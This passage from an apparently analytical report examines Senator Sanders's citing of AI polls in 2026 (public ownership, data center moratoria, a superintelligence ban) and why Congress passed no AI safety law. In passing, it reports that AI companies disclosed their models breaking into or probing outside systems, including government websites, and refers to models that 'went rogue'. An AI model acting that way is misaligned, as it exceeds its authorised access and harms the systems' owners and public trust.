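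## Sanders's later use of polls, June to December 2026

In his May post, Sanders asked Congress to regulate AI but didn't say how. Over the next seven months he proposed that the public take half the stock of the biggest AI companies, that those companies stop developing more advanced models, and that Congress ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. The poll numbers in support of his ideas stayed close to 70% as the ideas became more drastic.

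### Public ownership and the 69%

On June 18 Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and place the shares in a public fund. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

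The public would get control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could use them to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two, so that the public owned half of the AI part.

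Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But many AI companies pay shareholders little or nothing, so the fund would probably have to sell stock to raise that much. The office also says that if the companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is misleading because, although the government would not have paid for the shares, a fund with half the stock would bear half of any fall in the stock's value, and the payments to the public would shrink.

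In July Sanders wrote on X that "69% of Americans support my bill" to give the public a 50% stake in AI companies (Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says 69% of Americans Back His Plan for Public Ownership*). He linked to a CNBC report on a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, the same one in which 89% wanted companies to publish safety-test results. Verasight, which lists itself as the sponsor, did the interviews on June 18 and 19, just as Sanders was introducing the bill. It recruits some of its panel by random address and text message and some through online targeting, so the panel is neither fully probability-based nor fully opt-in.

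For this question, Verasight told respondents that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" and asked whether they supported or opposed the proposal. It randomly chose half the respondents to see Sanders's name and half to see only "a Senator." Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the results for both halves.

| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
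|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The 69% therefore comes from people who weren't told whose bill it was. Among those who were, 64% supported it, which is the better number for a claim about "my bill." The five-point difference could be due to chance, because Verasight's published margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample implies about 4 points for each half and more than 5 for the difference between them. Among Republicans, however, support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named Sanders (Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026)). His name seems to have brought support below half among the people he most needed to win over in 2026.

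Neither version offered a "not sure" option. Elsewhere in the survey, 35% said they weren't sure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 33% said they couldn't judge the motives behind the companies' own proposals. If a third of respondents had also chosen "not sure" on the stock transfer, support would have been about 46%, assuming those people would otherwise have split like everyone else, or about 52%, assuming they would have split evenly. The idea would still have been popular, with opposition around 20% or lower, but "69% of Americans" suggests that opinion is more settled than the survey can show, especially since most of the 69% chose "somewhat."

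The question accurately described the central provision of Sanders's bill. It used the word "require," so respondents could tell that the transfer would be compulsory, and it gave the right percentage. It did not mention the commission, the forced breakups, the sales threshold or the $1,000 payments. Some of these would probably have raised support and others lowered it. A "fund owned by the American public" sounds more appealing than one run by presidential nominees, though both descriptions are accurate.

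The omissions matter because less drastic versions of the idea had also been proposed. Fortune (2026) contrasts Sanders's plan with a "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI had proposed in April, to which companies would donate shares. Vice President JD Vance said in June that President Trump supported government stakes in major AI companies through something like a sovereign wealth fund. So a Republican could like the general idea without wanting a federal commission to control half the votes at every large AI company.

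Others on the right and in the technology industry rejected the bill. Webull's report mentions criticism from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and David Schwartz of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, who called the bill an attack on free speech. Schwartz may have meant that a commission with voting power could influence what chatbots tell people. Elon Musk preferred direct cash payments. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* adds the objections that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment. Verasight's respondents read none of these arguments before answering.

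### The 75% and data centers near home

On the weekend of August 22–23, Sanders wrote again about the data center moratorium that he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed in March. He said people had called them "radical," "crazy" and "extremists," and added, "Today, 75% of Americans agree and hundreds of candidates are responding" (Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026)).

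The number came from a poll for Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message from August 8 to 13, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The 75% figure is the share of voters who would oppose a new data center near where they live. It doesn't measure support for stopping construction across the country, which Sanders's bill would do.

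The Quinnipiac result that Sanders used in April had the same limit, since people who oppose a data center nearby may not mind one elsewhere. Even someone who dislikes data centers in general might prefer to let each county decide. A national moratorium would take that choice away from counties that want a data center.

Heatmap had already polled voters on a nationwide halt in May. Sanders could have accurately written that about six in ten agreed with him, including majorities of both parties.

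Not every pollster found majority support for halting data center construction. The title of RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* is more cautious than Sanders's post. In the results it covers, 14% gave negative views of AI itself as their top concern, while 18% named water use and another 18% named energy. Sanders wanted a moratorium mainly to slow AI down, but many of the people he counted as allies might be satisfied if a company recycled its water and built its own power plant.

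There is evidence that opposition goes beyond protecting one's own neighborhood. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* cites research by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, which found that people near proposed sites and people far from them were equally opposed. If a "not in my backyard" motive explained the results, opposition should have been strongest near the sites. The finding makes it more plausible that many opponents would also support a wider halt, though it doesn't show how many.

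Fortune (2026) reports that only 23% of Americans think there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who are sure, while Pew Research Center calculated that about 38% live within five miles of one. Many people therefore seem to live near a data center without having noticed it. New data centers are often much larger, but the gap still suggests that respondents were reacting more to what they had heard about data centers than to living near one.

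Opinions based on news reports can change quickly, and opinions about data centers had. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that opposition in Heatmap Pro's polling rose from 42% to 75% in the year to August, when 61% were strongly opposed. In June, Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, called voters' views "deeply fluid" and found that one in five had heard nothing about data centers. It also said voters were very receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power, a conclusion in which the group has an obvious interest. But the rise in strong opposition by August shows that views had mostly shifted in Sanders's favor.

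### From a pause letter to a ban

On August 10, two weeks before the data center post, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* quotes his warning that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

The letter's argument rested on the companies' own commitments rather than on public opinion. Each company had said it would stop or pause development if its systems became too dangerous to control. Sanders wrote that this had now happened, citing recent incidents in which the companies' models had gone rogue and the use of AI to create new viruses. Common Dreams quotes him describing continued development as "a betrayal of your own stated commitments." This argument was probably more awkward for the companies than a poll would have been,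 because they could say that voters don't understand AI but could not deny having made the promises. They could still dispute that their systems had become too dangerous to control, a judgment the promises largely left to them.

On September 3 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on September 23, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Press Releases*. As Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes it, the bill would:

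- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had safety rules and a process for reviewing models
- create a cabinet-level department to monitor powerful AI systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence
- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means forced dissolution
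- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by export controls.

The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. On X, Sanders described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

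A system that matches people is not smarter than any human. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If he was right, the permanent ban might cover a product already on sale. Poll respondents who support banning superintelligence are probably thinking of a future machine. A court or the new department would have to decide what counts as a "broad range".

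### The 68% poll

On September 9, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligent programs, while 25% were opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and people in smaller parties, and 63% among Republicans.

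With that many respondents, the textbook margin of error is under 3 points, so chance isn't a serious worry, but the wording could be. Common Dreams paraphrases the proposal but doesn't quote the question or say whether voters saw an argument against the bill. A sentence about China or lost medical research might have lowered support considerably. It is also unclear whether the question named Sanders. In Verasight's experiment, his name was associated with an 11-point drop among Republicans, and a similar drop here would have left their support at 52%.

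The survey also combined two proposals that people could reasonably judge differently into a single support-or-oppose question. Someone might welcome a pause of a year or two while the government wrote rules but not want to outlaw a technology forever. Another person might be happy to ban superintelligence, which seems remote, but object to stopping work on next year's chatbots. The bill's text was also still unpublished, so voters could not have been responding to its details.

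Even so, a clear majority for a policy this strict is striking, and the survey matches Sanders's proposal much more closely than any poll cited in his May post. It appeared one day after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Most of the interviews presumably took place before he resigned, so the publicity can't explain much of the result.

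Common Dreams doesn't report that Sanders cited the 68%. On the day the poll came out, he quoted AI researchers instead, writing that the "very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low. Because most of the 1,300 voters polled have never trained a model, the researchers' judgments are better evidence about whether AI might escape human control.

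### The December speech

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. No vote followed the speech, which Sanders used to promote the superintelligence bill. The bill had not moved since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he planned to reintroduce it in January.

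The speech repeated the May post's appeal almost word for word. "Congress must start listening to the American people," Sanders said, and have the courage to stand up to the technology industry's campaign money and lobbying (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But his evidence had changed. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), a preview based on his prepared remarks, he cited the November midterms as the source of the public's message. Votes were stronger evidence than polls for this part of his argument because people had made the effort to cast them.

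Giella mentions two polls in her account of the speech but doesn't attribute them to Sanders. One is a Gallup survey from the spring in which seven in ten adults opposed an AI data center in their area. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 48% were strongly opposed and 27% were in favor, including 7% strongly in favor. This was Gallup's first question on the subject. Like Heatmap Pro's, it was about the respondent's own area, not superintelligence.

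The other is a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders may have used this one, since Curi says Sanders planned to argue that fears for humanity's survival were spreading among the public. It is more relevant to his bill than the Gallup figure, but "at least moderate" groups people who think the danger is limited with people who think it is very high. In YouGov's second poll, far fewer people (22%) thought that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

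The Verasight survey that Sanders had cited in July also found that 46% of adults were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, nearly the same as the 47% who were very concerned about job losses. Only 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI, a difference that helps Sanders answer the China objection. This comparison between topics is more informative than the 85% who expressed any concern about loss of control, because respondents could choose only very, somewhat or not at all concerned.

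Sanders told the Senate that he was "not an expert" and that Congress should listen to experts as well as to the public. His argument about extinction rested mostly on the experts. He admitted that their fears might turn out to be wrong but said he would "rather be safe than sorry," and compared AI to a toy that injures children or a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Governments usually act against such toys and restaurants after someone has been hurt, whereas Sanders was asking Congress to act before the worst harm happened. Acting early can be sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but whether a ban is justified depends on how likely the harm is and what would be lost under the ban, and polls showing that most people favor caution don't measure either.

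### A comparison with the May post

None of the three poll figures Sanders cited in May was about a law that Congress could pass. The figures he cited later came closer to that, but not always as close as his wording implied.

| Figure | What people were said to support | What the pollster asked about | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: 70%, 77% and 97% | Regulation of AI by Congress | AI's pace, concern about industries, and rules in general | Loose |
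| July: 69% | Sanders's public ownership bill | A compulsory 50% stock transfer that "a Senator" had proposed | Close, but 64% when the question named him |
| August: 75% | A national moratorium on new data centers | A new data center near the respondent's home | Poor |
| September: 68%, from Data for Progress | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Both parts of the proposal together | Close to the announcement, less so to the bill's definition and penalties |
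| December: no figure clearly his | Action on AI by Congress | Local data centers and the risk to humanity, in polls reported alongside the speech | Loose |

Of the figures Sanders is known to have cited, the 69% matches its source most closely, mainly because Verasight asked about his proposal and published the exact wording. The 68% may match its source as well or better, but readers would need the full question to judge.

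Sanders misrepresented his source more in August than he had with the 77% figure in May. In May he had reported worry as belief, but the August poll found opposition to having a data center nearby, which he presented as support for his own bill. Readers would have had little reason to suspect this, since the poll and the bill were both about data centers.

### Democrats avoid the question

Sanders hoped politicians would follow the polls, but by August, potential Democratic presidential candidates were not lining up behind him. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run in 2028 whether they supported his call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that none embraced it and about half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

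Only Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, answered directly. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, before turning to America's need for a plan to supply enough energy. His question is a fair criticism of the August letter, which asked for a pause but included no rules for afterward. The September bill partly addresses this by ending the pause once a regulator is ready. The bill contains little about energy, which was Emanuel's main interest but is a different problem from losing control of AI.

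Almost none of the others criticized the idea either. Their silence suggests they saw risk in both opposing and joining Sanders. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought they were being "overly cautious" and might let a Republican such as Vance claim the issue first. He may be right about data centers, since Republican candidates for senator and governor had already endorsed pauses on them. A pause on AI itself was a newer proposal, and Axios asked about it before the Data for Progress survey came out.

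Several of the Democrats offered narrower policies on data centers. Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them." Kelly's position matches Heatmap Pro's 75% figure much better than Sanders's moratorium does, because it would give people who oppose a data center near home what they want. Among the possible candidates, only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed support for a data center pause, to varying degrees. Khanna's support was a change from February, when he had preferred conditions over a halt.

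Sanders found more support outside the presidential field. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, has backed similar proposals to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon had also joined Sanders in opposing data centers.

### Whether a pause would help the biggest companies

Some critics object that talk of superintelligence advertises the AI industry, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Axios mentions this objection in its report on the September announcement, along with the argument that society should focus on AI's more ordinary effects. The companies do benefit from seeming to own an extraordinary technology. But Coxon's warning doesn't look much like advertising, because he gave up his job at Anthropic to make it and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer,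 of acting irresponsibly.

A related worry is that strict regulation would entrench the largest companies. They can afford lawyers, safety tests and government reviews that might put a startup out of business. If development paused, the company with the best model could also keep selling it without competition from a better one. Many people already suspect the industry of wanting something like this. In Verasight's survey, 43% said industry-drafted rules mainly serve the companies, choosing an answer that mentioned blocking competition.

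Sanders's proposals would impose heavy losses on the large AI companies they supposedly protect. The ownership bill would take half their stock and give a public commission a say in their decisions, while exempting companies with sales under $200 million. The pause would affect the leading companies first, because they are building more advanced models and spending the most on them. If the ban's definition covers systems that only match people, they might also have to withdraw products they already sell. The objection that regulation protects large companies is stronger for the period after a pause, when every new model would need approval from a department that those companies would have the money to lobby. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting small developers from some of the rules, but a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if a small developer built it.

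## What Congress and voters did, May to December 2026

Sanders told Congress to listen to the American people and "not just the billionaires," which implied that Congress was ignoring what most people wanted on AI because of rich men in the industry. Congress clearly did little over the next seven months, but the reasons are harder to establish because money was only one of several obstacles.

### No general AI law

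By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members had proposed dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

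The table lists the main safety proposals other than Sanders's. Most of the details come from two 2026 Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Status in September |
|---|---|---|
| Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Too little support for a floor vote |
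| Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Too little support for a floor vote |
| Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Sens. John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), working with Ted Cruz (R) | Build on their earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability | Text unreleased, talks stalled |
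| Sens. Mark Warner (D) and Brian Schatz (D) | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards | Cruz objected on September 29 |

The House did pass a bill on data centers' electricity costs on September 16, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. It would require state regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power they need, but regulators could reject the standard. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) probably refers to this bill when it describes a "relatively toothless" electricity measure as the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election.

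That month, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax."

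Their opposition mattered especially because the speaker largely decides what the House votes on and the president can veto what it passes. A safety bill that both men opposed had little chance of becoming law in 2026, no matter how many voters liked the idea.

Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report. On September 29, Warner sought unanimous consent for one of them, his own bill. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless someone objects. Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he would rather have a role for "independent judges."

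One objection doesn't show how the whole Senate would have voted. The bill was too new to have a number, and a senator who wanted AI rules could reasonably refuse to pass them that way. But Cruz also chaired the Commerce Committee, where senators could have worked on the bill properly. He and Klobuchar said their own talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said this frustrated him.

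Warner told the Senate that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. If he was right, senators already shared the general wish to act that a 97% poll result roughly measures, but they hadn't agreed on what to do. Even the basic legal approach was unsettled. Besides the testing programs and safety boards in the table, senators were weighing a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Later, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

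### The fight over state laws

The hardest disagreement was over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate had rejected a ban on state AI regulation by 99 to 1 in July 2025, but by that November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

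In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise that would set federal requirements for developers and override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that their draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Each party could block a bill that lacked the part it cared about. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, while Cruz insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork of state laws."

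The states' AI rules were significant enough to fight over. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, seven laws on data centers' energy and water use, and a law against leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Lau and colleagues also report that Newsom vetoed other AI bills that labor unions had backed.

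A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave Americans with fewer AI rules than if Congress did nothing. Sanders's post asked Congress to regulate AI but didn't mention whether federal law should override state laws, and all three percentages he cited are compatible with either approach.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary agreements. In June, an executive order created a 30-day window in which companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gave the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

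On September 29, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones:

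- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- a company team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and when a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the signers agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually, so they did not rule out a law.

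The same day, an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). Sanders had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier. Pollsters who ask about a ban will now need to define "superintelligence."

The accord had no deadlines until December. The task force Trump set up to oversee AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on dates with the six companies on December 3. The companies promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says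 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord left out much of what Warner's bill would have required. The bill would have given the government access to new models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board, and companies choose and pay their auditors. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets those auditors' duties and punishes them for failing to meet them.

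Voluntary promises can also expose companies to antitrust suits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Within days, four customers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Companies that obey a statute have a much better defense against such a suit than companies that make a deal among themselves.

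In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and the accord's outside auditors partly meet that demand. Washington therefore responded to some of the public's concern, but in the way that burdened the industry least.

### What people wanted from the government

Three polls from the spring asked directly about government action.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel in February and March. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. Even among the roughly 240 respondents who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, nearly half said "too little."

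Among Republicans, 53% said the government had done "too little." The sample included 519 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of 5 to 6 points after allowing for weighting, so the true share may be below half. But only 7% of Republicans said the government had done too much, so a Republican member of Congress who voted for moderate AI rules would have had little to fear from voters who think there are already too many rules.

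Only 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government was doing enough, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Another 52% chose the federal government, and 15% chose the states. Supporters of preemption could cite the 52%, but someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override California's laws.

Naming politicians made responses far more partisan. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better or worse than Trump, 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. Agreement across parties on AI may not last if party leaders take opposing sides.

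Fox News interviewed 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, just before Sanders posted. Forty percent said it was "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was "very" urgent. Among voters 65 and older, 84% gave one of those two answers, compared with 69% of those under 30. Asked what regulations should put first, 80% of all voters and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public interest over promoting innovation.

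In the same poll, 51% of voters would give the federal government a great deal of responsibility, 54% would give that much to the tech industry, and 39% to the states. Since 77% called federal action urgent, at least 26% must have wanted Washington to act soon without giving it a great deal of the responsibility. The White House Accord could fit that view as easily as Warner's bill, although some of those voters may have chosen the next-highest answer.

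In a mid-May poll, two-thirds of adults thought federal policy probably or certainly would not make sure people use AI appropriately (CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). Republicans were divided, and most Democrats and independents were doubtful. Some doubters presumably shared Sanders's view that Congress wouldn't try. Others may have thought it would try and fail, which is a reason to be wary of a new federal agency.

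### Money on both sides

In April Sanders wrote that the AI industry had spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. In June he told NPR that the industry would spend "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" on the coming election.

Sanders's figure of $185 million is close to the total of two sums that were public at the time. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into elections. Together these make $190 million, though Sanders may have used a different sum.

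His description of the money is less accurate. Leading the Future began 2026 with about $70 million in hand, so the industry had raised or promised much of the total but not spent it. Meta's $65 million was for state races, so it could do little to influence Congress. Leading the Future also wanted Congress to act, though not in the way Sanders meant. It wanted one national framework to replace the state laws.

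Groups that favored regulation also had money. Anthropic said in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, so the industry's side clearly had the advantage. The donation is awkward for both camps because it came from an AI company. Sanders leaves out Anthropic when he portrays billionaires as united against regulation, and critics can fairly ask whether Anthropic wants rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

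Political scientists have long studied whether such money changes what Congress does. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three of four cases, contributions had no statistically detectable effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Members' party, beliefs and constituents explained their votes much better than contributions did.

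That finding is only partly relevant to AI. The studies predate super PACs, which first appeared in 2010, and they examined recorded votes, which the main AI safety bills never received. Money may have more influence before a bill reaches a vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. In a randomly chosen share of the requests, the group said the attendees were donors, which made senior officials three to four times as likely to attend. A company that gets a meeting can object to a bill before most voters have heard of it.

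Super PACs can also influence members of Congress through fear. The industry targeted Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had written AI safety legislation as a state lawmaker, and he lost. His defeat may have had other causes, but it could still deter members who want to avoid being targeted from supporting AI regulation.

AI companies had mixed results in Congress. By December they had still not obtained a federal override of state laws, despite asking for one for well over a year, so Congress was not simply doing what they wanted. They did avoid strict federal rules, but that was the easiest outcome to get because one chamber, one committee or 41 senators can stop a bill.

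### The midterm measures

In the midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella. Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" in his December speech.

But 46 of 47, or 98%, can mislead in much the same way as the 97% in his May post, because it counts measures rather than people. A measure that passes with 52% of the vote counts the same as one that passes with 90%. If about 70% of people oppose a data center in their area, as Gallup found, nearly every local vote on the subject should go against data centers, even though three in ten people disagree.

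The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either. Measures like these usually reach the ballot because residents have gathered signatures or local officials are under pressure, so places with strong opposition were more likely to vote than places that welcomed data centers. Giella doesn't list the 47 places or describe the restrictions, which could range from a ban to a rule about noise.

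Most important for Sanders's argument, a measure restricting data centers isn't a vote on AI safety or on Congress. Residents could vote to protect their water supply and then reelect a representative who opposed every AI bill. Giella calls the pushback against data centers "a major driver of votes" in the midterms, but the results of the measures can't show that AI decided many people's choice of candidate. Democrats did well in November, as the party out of power usually does in a midterm. Voters had many other reasons to be unhappy with the party in charge, and in polls before the election they ranked AI below inflation and the economy.

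State and local governments did more to regulate data centers than Congress did to regulate any part of AI. By June, two state legislatures had passed a moratorium and hundreds of communities were considering limits, Sanders told NPR. Largely the same companies had lobbied and donated in Washington. If their money were enough to stop regulation, it should have been at least as effective with county boards as with Congress.

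### Whether policy follows opinion

The best-known study of who gets their way in American politics is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, measured how many powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

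Considered alone, middle-income people's opinions seemed to matter a lot. A policy's estimated chance of adoption rose by 64 percentage points as their support went from the bottom of its range to the top. But middle-income and affluent people usually supported the same policies, with a correlation of 0.78. When Gilens and Page put middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups into one model, the estimate for middle-income people fell to 3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was 76 points for the affluent and 56 for interest groups. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups.

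Three replies use the same data to argue that ordinary people do better than this. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns points out that even when the affluent and the middle differ in how much they support a policy, they tend to rank policies in the same order. A government that followed only the affluent would therefore do roughly what the middle wanted. Gilens and Page had anticipated something like this and called it "democracy by coincidence," because the middle gets its way only while the affluent happen to agree.

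In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir questions the estimate itself. When two groups' opinions are so closely related, it is hard to separate their influence statistically. Bashir ran the method on simulated data and found that it could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. He also notes that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in which policies became law.

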